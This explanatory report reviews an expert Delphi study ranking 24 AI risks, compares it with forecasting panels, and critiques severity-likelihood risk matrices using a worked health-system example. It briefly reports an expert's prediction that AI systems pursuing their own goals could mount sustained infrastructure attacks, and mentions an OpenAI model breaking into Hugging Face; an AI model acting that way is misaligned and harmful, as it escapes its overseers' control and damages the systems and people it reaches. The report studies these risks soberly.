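Saeri and colleagues, at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method to compare 24 AI risks. They emailed people from a database of authors, conference attendees and referrals, and asked them to nominate colleagues. They also approached others through professional networks and let people nominate themselves through a public form. Applicants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The 272 who qualified came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe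 or North America. Nearly half of those who named an employer worked at universities, while 12 worked in government and nine at frontier AI companies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design, but the researchers state that it did not influence the results.

Each expert ticked the risks they knew about and gave detailed ratings only for those, so the number of raters ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

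For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. An answer of 10/20/30/25/15, for example, puts a 15% chance on catastrophe (more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or comparable political and social harm). The experts did this for two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no safeguards specific to AI. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

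The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) finished all three. Between rounds, the researchers sent out charts of the answers, the experts' anonymized comments, and AI-written summaries of those comments. On the risk that AI systems pursue their own goals, one expert predicted that by 2030 models could do 40 to 80 hours of engineering work alone and use that ability for sustained attacks on infrastructure. Others replied that AI systems have no goals of their own. More rounds might not settle a dispute like this, because it is partly about what a goal is.

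The questionnaire automatically filled in each expert's earlier answers. This saved the experts a lot of work, but it also made it easiest to leave an answer unchanged. An answer that stayed the same for three rounds may therefore reflect a settled opinion or a wish to finish the form.

### The highest-rated risks

Saeri and colleagues calculated each risk's mean severity by multiplying each level's number, from 1 to 5, by its share of the points. These are the five highest scores:

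| Risk | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5% to 10% |

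The intervals come from bootstrapping, in which a computer repeatedly redraws the panel at random from its own members and recalculates the average each time. They show how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts, but not how wrong all such experts might be. The scores are so close that the order within the top five means little.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The researchers did not ask how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would happen. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely. But a single war fought with AI weapons could count under several of the risks, and the more the risks overlap, the lower the combined chance.

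According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, most established frameworks for risk governance would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". The frameworks that Saeri and colleagues cite for this come from dam safety, where engineers have a long record of how often dams fail. The researchers describe their own percentages as a summary of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. The experts' answers are a good reason to study these risks more closely, but they are weaker evidence than an engineer's failure rate.

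Mitigation lowered the mean severity of every risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, and it also changed the order of the risks. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by 10 percentage points to 7%, while environmental harm stayed at 12%, level with weapons and dangerous capabilities. Inequality and unemployment, at 11%, also remained above 10%, as did power centralisation. One expert said the risk of power centralisation persists because the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

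A large fall in a risk's score may mean the experts think the risk is easy to reduce, but Saeri and colleagues point out that risks with high scores had further to fall. The researchers did not ask the experts which safeguards would work or what they would cost.

### What an average severity score hides

Suppose one expert divides the points 10/20/30/25/15 and another 0/0/85/15/0. Both answers have a mean severity of 3.15, yet the first expert sees a 15% chance of catastrophe and the second sees none. If these two answers described different risks, a list sorted by mean severity would rank the risks equally.

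The two answers tie because the mean treats the five levels as equally spaced, so going from severe to catastrophic counts the same as going from negligible to minor. On the study's financial scale, each level covers losses many times larger than the one below it. Suppose a typical loss is $10 million at the substantial level, $1 billion at severe and $1 trillion at catastrophic. The first answer then implies an expected loss of about $150 billion, almost a thousand times the roughly $160 million implied by the second.

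The same thing happens in the study's top five, where false information scores only 0.05 below dangerous capabilities on mean severity but has a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. A government worried about the worst cases would treat the two very differently. A newspaper or a hospital might care more about the middle of the severity scale, where much of the harm from false information lies.

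The averages also hide disagreement among the experts. A mean of 21.5% could come from a panel in which everyone says roughly that, or from one in which a quarter say 80% and the rest say 2%. The interval around the figure for dangerous capabilities suggests a panel closer to the second case. If all 120 experts who claimed knowledge of that risk rated it, the interval's width implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points between individuals. Since no one can answer below zero, a standard deviation larger than the mean usually means that many experts gave low figures and a minority gave very high ones. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI. Anyone who uses the 21.5% figure should therefore also look at the distribution of answers, which the researchers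 have made public.

### Rated severity and stated concern

Saeri and colleagues also showed all 24 risks to all 272 experts and asked them to choose up to three that concerned them most. If everyone had chosen three at random, about 12.5% of the experts would have picked each risk. Only 26.8% picked the leading risk, weapons and cyberattacks. Next came power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (both 21.6%).

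Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth by concern but 20th by severity. The researchers suggest that people outside a field may pick risks they have heard a lot about, or that the experts may care about something the severity scale leaves out. The second explanation seems plausible here, because a lonely person's dependence on a chatbot or a doctor's slow loss of skill is hard to place on a scale built around casualties, dollars and rights.

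When the experts rated 14 economic sectors, they judged health care highly vulnerable to overreliance, discrimination and loss of privacy (a median of 4 out of 5 for each). A hospital would therefore be unwise to put overreliance near the bottom of its own list just because it ranks low for severity overall. A risk can do moderate damage worldwide and still be one of the worst problems in a clinic, where a nurse may give a wrong dose because the screen showed it.

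### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

For most risks, the experts rated information (which includes publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications), finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. They gave lower ratings to sectors that use less AI, such as hotels, farming and the arts.

The experts also rated seven kinds of actor on vulnerability and responsibility. They rated users of AI and members of the public affected by its decisions as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, and the companies that supply computing power and data as mostly only minimally vulnerable. They assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and very little to the affected public. Saeri and colleagues note that the relation between passengers and airlines is similar, but that aviation has mandatory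 standards, enforcement and liability to make the responsible parties act.

Some experts objected to this division. One compared AI to a knife, arguing that if the law blamed manufacturers for stabbings, they would make blunt knives and criminals would use clubs. Another argued that cloud companies deserve more blame than they get, because many developers switch on the cloud provider's bias detector and trust it to work. The health system could easily have bought its biased screening tool from a specialist developer who relied on a cloud provider's test, in which case each of the three could blame another. Evidence about who suffers from the tool's errors would not settle how to divide the blame, which is why Saeri and colleagues call disagreement about vulnerability largely empirical and disagreement about responsibility largely normative.

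For these ratings, the researchers defined consensus as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median and a minimum share falling exactly on it (more than 60% according to the main text, more than 50% according to the supplement). The panel reached consensus on 81% of the actor-risk pairs with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The scale probably contributes to this difference, because experts who disagree about how extreme a vulnerability is must all tick 5, while those who disagree about a moderate one can choose different scores.

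### Objections to the panel and the questions

People who are worried about AI may be more likely to spend three months on a study of its risks. Saeri and colleagues accept this, particularly for experts who nominated themselves. They invited 826 people by direct email or through nominations by colleagues, and 163 completed the survey. If all 163 are among the 272, about 40% of the panel came through the open form or professional networks. Comparing the invited experts' ratings with the rest would show whether self-nomination made a difference, but not how the 663 invited people who did not complete the survey would have answered. Some people outside the field of AI risk are also concerned. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that a sizable minority of respondents fear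 a future in which humans lose control of AI.

The panel might overstate every risk without changing the order. Letting experts rate only their own fields is more damaging to a ranking, because a different group scores each risk. If the 34 people who rated environmental harm are more pessimistic by temperament than the 163 who rated transparency, environmental harm will rank too high. The researchers reply that telling 24 technical risks apart takes specialist knowledge. They also had the whole panel choose its top concerns, and weapons and power centralisation came near the top of both that list and the list based on expert ratings.

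A fuller check is possible because the average expert claimed knowledge of more than eight of the 24 risks, so the groups of raters overlap a great deal. An analyst could use all of each person's answers to estimate how harshly that person tends to rate, then adjust the averages. The number of risks each expert claimed to know also raises the question of how deep that expertise is, since few people know eight fields well enough to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in each.

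The scenarios are also vague. "Pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" could mean a few voluntary tests or a strict licensing law. Saeri and colleagues say they deliberately kept the description short, because a precise figure, such as a percentage of GDP, might have anchored the experts on a number few of them could interpret. They admit that different experts probably imagined different policies. The six experts who tested the questionnaire understood the phrase as realistic, near-term measures, which is reassuring but still allows a wide range of policies.

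Neither scenario is a forecast, so an organisation that wants the actual chance of a catastrophe has to estimate how likely each scenario is. If both are equally likely, the figure for dangerous capabilities is about 17% rather than 21.5%.

The experts also had to decide what to compare AI with. One described statistical formulas that overestimate kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die. The expert asked whether all those deaths count as harm from the formulas, given that the alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover. Counting every death would make the formulas look terrible, but they might look harmless if the count included only deaths that the blood test would have prevented.

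When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader named Vasco Grilo raised a similar point. He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of AI alone. If they would hardly change, he suggested, AI may not have increased the risks but only become associated with them, because people now use it for practically everything. This is a good objection for hazards such as fraud and war, which existed long before AI. Asking experts for both the total chance of the harm and the chance without AI would have answered it.

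### A comparison with forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute put a question similar to Grilo's to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which consists of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert attributes about two thirds of the total risk this century to AI if AI progresses rapidly, and about 30% if it progresses slowly. Some of those who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it, which is the kind of association Grilo worried about.

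The forecasters' probabilities look far lower than those in the MIT study. For a catastrophe of that size caused by AI, the median expert gave a probability of 0.08% by 2030 if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Saeri and colleagues quote figures of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 from earlier forecasting exercises. They reply that those forecasters used a much stricter definition. The forecasters' threshold was 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, compared with a million in the MIT study, and they could not count a financial crash or the end of democracy. The different definitions explain part of the gap, but they don't show that the panel's figures are right.

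The institute's panel also estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The chance by 2031 is between about 16% and 25%, depending on whether the panel's "one in four" for that date assumes that such an event will happen eventually. This estimate covers every kind of AI disaster with at least 50 deaths, yet it is roughly the same as the MIT panel's figure for dangerous capabilities alone with a threshold of a million.

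The two panels could still both be right if the MIT experts were thinking mainly of money or politics. The institute asked about a single event, whereas the MIT experts rated harm over five years. That difference matters a lot for fraud. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Even if AI progresses slowly, the institute's median expert expects losses of $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Interpolating for the missing years gives a total of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. An expert who attributes three fifths of that sum to AI could rate fraud as a near-certain catastrophe, while one who pictures a single enormous scam might put the chance at 1%.

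The experts could choose the catastrophic level without expecting any deaths, but press coverage did not make this clear. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a 20% chance of AI acquiring dangerous weapons abilities or doing harm on a scale that "could kill millions".

The forecasting institute reports medians and the MIT researchers report means. Answers about dangerous capabilities are widely spread, and their median is probably well below the 21.5% mean, so some of the gap between the two groups may disappear if both use the same measure. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. That is a loose standard for a priority list, since a factor of two can move the health system's attack from first place to last.

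Superforecasters are not obviously a better source, though. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters exchanged arguments and made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%. For human extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%.

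Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the tournament's predictions with what happened on the first 38 questions to come due. Experts in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is good evidence for asking a panel rather than only its most impressive member.

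Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, so they did not underrate all technical progress. Forecasters who underestimate how soon AI will gain new abilities may also underestimate how soon those abilities could cause harm. But harm also depends on defences, and none of the 38 questions tested predictions of large-scale AI harm.

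In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risks. Weighting them by accuracy, as Cooke's method does, would have left the group's estimate of catastrophic risk roughly unchanged. Weighting may change the estimate much more for the health system's attack, where the test questions can be close to the real question.

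Expert estimates also go out of date. The MIT panel gave its last answers in November 2025, eight months before an OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Some of the experts who rated cyberattacks might answer differently now. The health system could ask its five specialists the same question every year, with the same definition and time span, to see whether their estimates of the attack's frequency are rising.

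## Severity-likelihood matrices and their errors

The five specialists' estimates of attack frequency for the health system ranged from once in 20 years to once in 1,000 years. A manager with one afternoon to finish the list may prefer to write "unlikely". A risk matrix allows this because it requires only a likelihood band and a severity band for each hazard.

### How to build and read a matrix

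*Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary in the oil-industry journal JPT of research by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, describes the usual steps for using a risk matrix. A company first chooses the number of bands and colours. Five rows by five columns is the most common size. The company then lists the possible events, estimates the probability and consequence of each, places each in a cell and ranks them by cell colour or score. Green usually means the risk is acceptable, yellow that someone should monitor it, and red that the company must reduce it.

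Australian government agencies use this method for AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) has officials rate the likelihood and consequence of each kind of risk, read the overall rating from a matrix and explain it in writing. In the matrix that accompanies the agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, an event with the worst consequences is a medium risk if it is rare and a high risk if it is unlikely. The agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* describes the consequence levels in words. For example, a technical fault that briefly inconveniences people without blocking their access to a service is "insignificant".

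The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, also accepts matrices, alongside risk scores and probability distributions. One of its examples pairs a likelihood of "unlikely" with a severity of "high", and another pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. The second is much easier for an outsider to check. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, mention that intelligence analysts have taken "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

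### The four hazards in a five-by-five matrix

Suppose the health system avoids vague words and defines its bands in numbers.

| Band | Events per year | Loss per event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.02 | Under $10,000 |
| 2 | 0.02 to 0.2 | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 1 | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4 | 1 to 100 | $1 million to $100 million |
| 5 | Over 100 | Over $100 million |

The managers then multiply the two band numbers, as many organisations do.

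| Hazard | Likelihood band | Severity band | Score | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage of an AI service | 4 | 4 | 16 | $6 million |
| Biased screening tool | 5 | 2 | 10 | $8 million |
| Wrong advice from a chatbot | 5 | 1 | 5 | $10 million |
| AI-assisted attack on the network | 1 | 5 | 5 | $12 million |

This ranking is almost the reverse of the ranking by expected loss. The four hazards form six pairs, and the matrix ranks five in the wrong order and ties the sixth. Tossing a coin for each pair would get three right on average.

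The mistakes have fairly small consequences here, because the largest expected loss is only twice the smallest. However, if attacks came once in ten years, their expected loss would be $120 million a year, but their score would rise only to 10. Outages would still rank first, even though their expected loss would be only a twentieth as large.

### Range compression and poor resolution

The best-known critique of this method is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) by the risk analyst Tony Cox. One fault he identifies is "range compression", which means that a matrix can give identical ratings to very different risks. The cell that holds the outages covers anything from one event a year at $1 million to 100 events a year at $100 million each, so expected annual losses of $1 million and $10 billion get the same 16 points.

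Bands without an upper limit are worse. The chatbot harms 2,000 people a year and the screening tool 400, but both are in the top likelihood band, so their likelihood ratings don't reflect the fivefold difference. Cox gives an example based on a US military safety standard, in which one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably belong in the highest frequency category, and the ten-pound leak gets the higher rating because each spill is bigger, even though the one-ounce leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel describe a severity scale whose top band starts at $20 million and would also include a $50 billion loss, roughly what BP lost in the 2010 Macondo oil-well blowout.

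At the edge of a band, a tiny change in frequency changes the score too much. An attack expected once in 51 years scores 5, and one expected once in 49 years scores 10. Between once in 51 years and once in 10,000 years, the score stays at 5, although this range includes every frequency at which the attack would tie with one of the other three hazards.

The score also depends on what the managers count as one event. If they record wrong advice by the quarter, they count four events a year costing $2.5 million each. The expected annual loss is still $10 million, but the score rises from 5 to 16, the same as for outages. A department head could raise the chatbot's priority just by changing the reporting period.

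Cox estimates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can rank two hazards with certainty only if the smallest risk in one hazard's cell exceeds the largest risk in the other's. None of the health system's six pairs meets this condition.

### When frequent harms are mild and rare harms are severe

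Range compression on its own would make a matrix uninformative, but it wouldn't normally make it worse than guessing. That happens when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the frequent harms tend to be mild and the severe ones rare. Cox demonstrated it with a matrix of only four cells. In Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, the relationship he assumed appears as:

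frequency = z − severity

Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, the matrix divides each at 0.5, and every hazard's severity and frequency add up to z = 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 then has a frequency of 0.35, and the matrix rates it low because both numbers are below 0.5. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 has a frequency of 0.05, and the matrix rates it medium because one number is above 0.5. But severity times frequency is 0.14 for the first hazard and only 0.035 for the second. Every low-rated hazard in this example has a product of at least 0.125 and every medium-rated hazard has a smaller one, so the ratings put every low-medium pair in the wrong order.

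The health system's hazards follow this pattern closely: the most frequent hazard costs the least per event, and the rarest costs the most. Many organisations probably have similar lists, because they have already dealt with most hazards that were both common and disastrous.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested how much Cox's concern matters in practice, using real data on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. They took frequencies from Canadian records for 1987 to 1996 and assigned severities by judgment. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, about as negative as Cox's argument could require. Risks in the "low" category differed by a factor of about 1,000, which confirmed the range compression, but no infection rated "medium" had a smaller risk than one rated "low". To produce such a reversal, the researchers had to generate four artificial hazards from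 a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated low. They conclude that Cox's concern is valid but had limited practical scope in this case. Twelve infections in one country are too few to show how often reversals occur elsewhere.

### Cox's three axioms

Cox also asked what a matrix would have to look like to agree with the underlying numbers. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post about Cox's paper, explains his three axioms:

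- **Weak consistency:** every risk in the top category (red) is larger than every risk in the bottom category (green).
- **Betweenness:** a small rise in likelihood and severity can't move a hazard straight from green to red without passing through a category in between.
- **Consistent colouring:** risks of equal size get the same colour.

No matrix can fully satisfy the third condition, consistent colouring. An expected loss of $10 million a year can come from 2,000 events a year at $5,000 each, ten a year at $1 million each, or one $1 billion event every hundred years. On a chart of frequency against severity, these combinations lie on a downward-sloping curve. Cell edges are horizontal and vertical, so the curve has to pass through the inside of some cells, and those cells contain risks both above and below $10 million a year. Cox therefore enforces consistent colouring only for red and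 green and allows the middle category to be mixed.

Even this weaker version allows few designs. A red cell can't share an edge with a green one, because an equal-risk curve through that edge would leave some points in the green cell with higher risks than some in the red. No cell in the bottom row or left column can be red, since those cells include hazards with almost no likelihood or almost no severity. A three-by-three matrix with three colours has only one valid colouring: green for the whole left column and bottom row, red for the top right corner and yellow for the other three cells. If hazards are spread evenly over that matrix, only about 12% of random pairs will have one red hazard and one green, and those are the only pairs the colours always rank correctly.

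In larger matrices, Cox's theorem again requires the left column and bottom row to be green, and it also bars red from the second column and second row. The Australian matrix for AI breaks both rules, with two medium ratings in its bottom row and a high rating in the row above. It would be a mistake to correct the matrix for those reasons alone.

 

The health system's attack belongs in the bottom row and wrong advice in the left column, so Cox's colouring would make the two largest expected losses green. This happens because the lowest bands start at zero, which makes a single colour cover both a once-a-century attack and one that will almost certainly never happen. An agency that rates rare disasters as medium at least errs on the side of caution.

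### Arithmetic with ranks

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 faults of matrices, many of which come from treating ranks as quantities. Band numbers are ordinal, like school grades, so they show which band is higher but not by how much. Replacing "unlikely" with 1 and "severe" with 5 makes it look reasonable to multiply them, although nobody would try to multiply the words.

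The choice of numbers is arbitrary, and it affects the result. If the health system numbers its bands from 0 to 4, wrong advice and the attack both score zero, as though they posed no risk. If it numbers them from 5 down to 1, so that the lowest product is the worst, outages lose their lead and tie with bias. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found descending scales in five of the 30 oil-industry papers they reviewed. They also found that modest changes to the bands' limits could reorder a ranking.

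Organisations can also choose the formula that combines likelihood and severity. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (2025), on AI used in medicine, describes three: one averages the two ratings, one favours risks that are high on both, and one gives more weight to severity. The same ratings could produce a different priority list depending on the formula.

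Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method engineers use to find the ways a product or process can fail, adds a third rating. Its risk priority number is:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Each rating usually runs from 1 to 10, and a high detection rating means the failure is hard to notice. Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives a fatal dose, with ratings of 10, 2 and 3, and a booking page is sometimes slow, with ratings of 4, 4 and 4. Multiplying the ratings gives 60 for the fatal dose and 64 for the slow page, so the slow page ranks higher. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which applies FMEA to cancer treatment with particle beams, acknowledges that multiplication can give too much weight to middling ratings, and that averaging several people's ratings has no justification either.

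Krisper also questions whether being detectable makes a hazard less severe. Detection doesn't change severity, but it can prevent harm. If a nurse catches nine out of ten wrong answers before a patient acts on them, harmful events fall from 2,000 a year to 200. That reduction belongs in the frequency, where its size is clear. Lowering a detection rating from 6 to 3 halves the score whether the nurse catches a tenth of the errors or nearly all of them.

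### Logarithmic scores

The simplest repair keeps the addition of scores but makes the scores mean something. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give it, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and that of 0.01 is −2. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers:

log(expected loss) = log(frequency) + log(loss per event)

| Hazard | Log of frequency | Log of loss per event | Sum |
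|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack on the network | −2.00 | 9.08 | 7.08 |
| Wrong advice from a chatbot | 3.30 | 3.70 | 7.00 |
| Biased screening tool | 2.60 | 4.30 | 6.90 |
| Outage of an AI service | 0.30 | 6.48 | 6.78 |

The order now matches expected loss. A difference of 1 between two sums means a tenfold difference in expected loss, and a difference of 0.3 means about a twofold difference. All four sums lie within 0.3 of one another, so modest errors in the estimates could change the order.

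A manager who knows the frequency and loss this precisely could multiply them. Logarithms are more useful when she knows only the rough size of each. Suppose every band covers a factor of ten and its number is the power of ten at its lower limit. The attack then scores −2 + 9 = 7, and the other three hazards score 6. Hazards with equal scores can differ by a factor of almost 100, and a hazard one point below another may be up to ten times larger, but a hazard two points below another is always smaller. Errors in the original matrix have no such limit because its bands are open-ended.

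*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses likelihood levels of this kind, each ten times as probable as the one below. The levels measure the chance of harm per attempt. The health system's chatbot, which causes harm once in 2,000 answers, would have the same likelihood level whether it answered 4 million questions a year or 400. Anyone using these levels for a priority list would therefore also have to account for exposure.

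Krisper's objection to arithmetic on ranks is much weaker here, because these band numbers are rounded logarithms, so the distances between them are meaningful. The objection applies fully to the Australian consequence levels, because no one has specified how many times worse "major" is than "moderate".

### Simulation and loss-exceedance curves

Krisper would rather abandon matrices. He recommends that analysts instead estimate a plausible range for each input and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random values from those ranges many thousands of times. For the health system, each run would represent one year. The computer would draw a frequency for each hazard, then a number of events, then a loss for each event, and add up the losses. After 100,000 simulated years, the analysts could calculate the share of years with losses above any given amount. A graph of these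 shares is called a loss-exceedance curve.

A few points on the curves show what the averages leave out. The table assumes that events are independent and that each causes its average loss.

| Chance that a year's loss exceeds | Wrong advice | Biased tool | Outages | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 59% | 1% |
| $11 million | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 14% | 1% |
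| $100 million | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 1% |

Which hazard comes first depends on how large a loss the managers are worried about. Wrong advice and bias are almost certain to cost more than $5 million, outages are the most likely to cost more than $11 million, and only the attack could plausibly cost more than $100 million. Krisper compares the curve with an organisation's "risk appetite", which is the highest chance it will accept of losing each amount. If the managers will accept at most a 0.5% chance of losing $100 million in a year, only the attack exceeds that limit.

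The simulation can also reflect the specialists' disagreement. If it picks one of their five frequencies at random for each simulated year, the chance of a loss above $100 million is about 1.3%. A separate curve for each specialist would be more informative, because their answers imply chances from 0.1% to almost 5%.

None of this improves the inputs, and a curve drawn from five guesses can look much more reliable than the guesses are. Krisper concedes that a quantitative model, too, can omit an important factor, and that years may pass before anyone learns whether an estimate was right.

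### The case for keeping matrices

In *What's right with risk matrices?*, the risk consultant Talbot (2017) accepts Cox's criticisms but thinks they matter mainly when people use a matrix on its own. He values matrices because they are quick, give a workshop something to discuss and show the result at a glance. In one of his examples, staff first rate the chance of someone slipping on a wet kitchen floor as "unlikely". Filling in the matrix gives them a reason to check the records, and they change the rating after finding more than seven such accidents in ten years.

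He also recommends describing each risk by its consequence, the asset affected, the source and the event, which would improve any ranking method. "Loss of patient data" is too vague to rate, but "criminals use AI to steal patient records, leading to fines and lawsuits" is much easier, and two teams working separately are more likely to agree on its rating.

Some of his defence is weaker. He reasonably argues that it hardly matters whether a risk comes third or fourth, but the health system's matrix puts the largest risk last. He also says that adding the two ranks gives the same priorities as multiplying them. It often does, but ranks of 5 and 1 have a larger sum than ranks of 2 and 3 (6 versus 5) and a smaller product (5 versus 6).

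Better design can prevent some of the errors. Baybutt (2016) considers ranking reversal one of the most significant flaws of matrices, and *Designing risk matrices to avoid risk ranking reversal errors* describes how to address it in process safety, the prevention of accidents such as chemical leaks and explosions. Vatanpour and colleagues point to drinking-water plans in Alberta, Canada, where numerical scores for frequency and consequence determine each risk's place in the matrix. They advise keeping matrices, provided that the result informs a decision and doesn't replace it.

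There is little direct evidence on whether matrices lead to better decisions. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel could not find a published scientific study showing that they do. A matrix is probably good enough to sort 60 hazards into those that need a closer look and those that can wait, as long as every rare but very severe hazard gets a closer look regardless of its score.

### How people read a matrix

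Even a well-designed matrix can mislead people who misunderstand its scales. Sutherland and colleagues studied this problem using matrices modelled on the UK National Risk Register, the British government's public assessment of the main risks facing the country. The 2017 register sorts each risk's reasonable worst case into one of five likelihood bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%. Each limit between bands is five times the one before. The bands are numbered 1 to 5, so a reader could easily assume that a risk in band 4 is twice as likely as one in band 2, when it is about 25 times as likely.

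In the first of two online experiments, 1,426 people in the UK answered questions about imaginary flood risks using either a matrix or a short paragraph with the same information. On 18 questions about comparing risks, people with a standard matrix averaged 7.60 correct answers and those with the text averaged 7.21, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People with a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right averaged 7.75, slightly better than those with the text.

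The second experiment, with 1,273 people, tested a change of labels. Half the participants saw bands numbered 1 to 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The average score was 7.61 with the first set of labels and 10.39 with the second. The second set made it easy to work out how many times more likely one risk was than another, which some questions asked, but the improvement remained without those questions.

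The new labels are an easy improvement for any matrix whose bands grow by a constant factor. They would not fix the health system's matrix, where one band covers a factor of five and another a factor of 100. Outages would still come first and the attack would still tie for last. The participants were members of the public looking at one or two risks at a time, and experienced risk managers comparing 20 might respond differently.

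When participants could reduce either a flood's likelihood or its impact by one band for the same cost, they chose impact slightly more often, in about 55% of cases in the first experiment. If each band on both scales is five times the one below it, either choice reduces expected loss by the same amount. The preference for reducing impact may still be reasonable, because it also protects against a single ruinous event.

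### Matrices for weather warnings

Weather services have to fill in risk matrices every day, and they soon see what weather followed. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025), from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, sets out a stricter method for filling them in. It starts from the matrix that the UK Met Office uses to choose between yellow, amber and red warnings.

Assessing each severity category separately can give the less dangerous forecast the higher warning. Suppose a warning requires a probability of at least 10% in some category. Forecast A gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain, and forecast B gives an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse. Forecast B leads to a yellow warning and forecast A to none, although A has a 27% chance of at least moderate rain and B only 11%.

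Taggart and Wilke solve this by nesting the categories as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". The forecaster chooses a likelihood band for each one, and the highest warning level among the chosen cells applies. In their example for Sydney, the categories begin at 100, 150 and 200 millimetres of rain in 24 hours.

The same approach would help with a hazard whose harms vary widely. Suppose four of the chatbot's 2,000 harmful answers each year cost $2 million apiece and the rest cost about $1,000 each. The average is still about $5,000, so the ordinary matrix gives wrong advice a score of 5. With nested categories, the managers would also ask how often a single answer costs $1 million or more. This happens four times a year, which puts that harm in band 4 for both likelihood and severity and gives it a score of 16, the same as outages.

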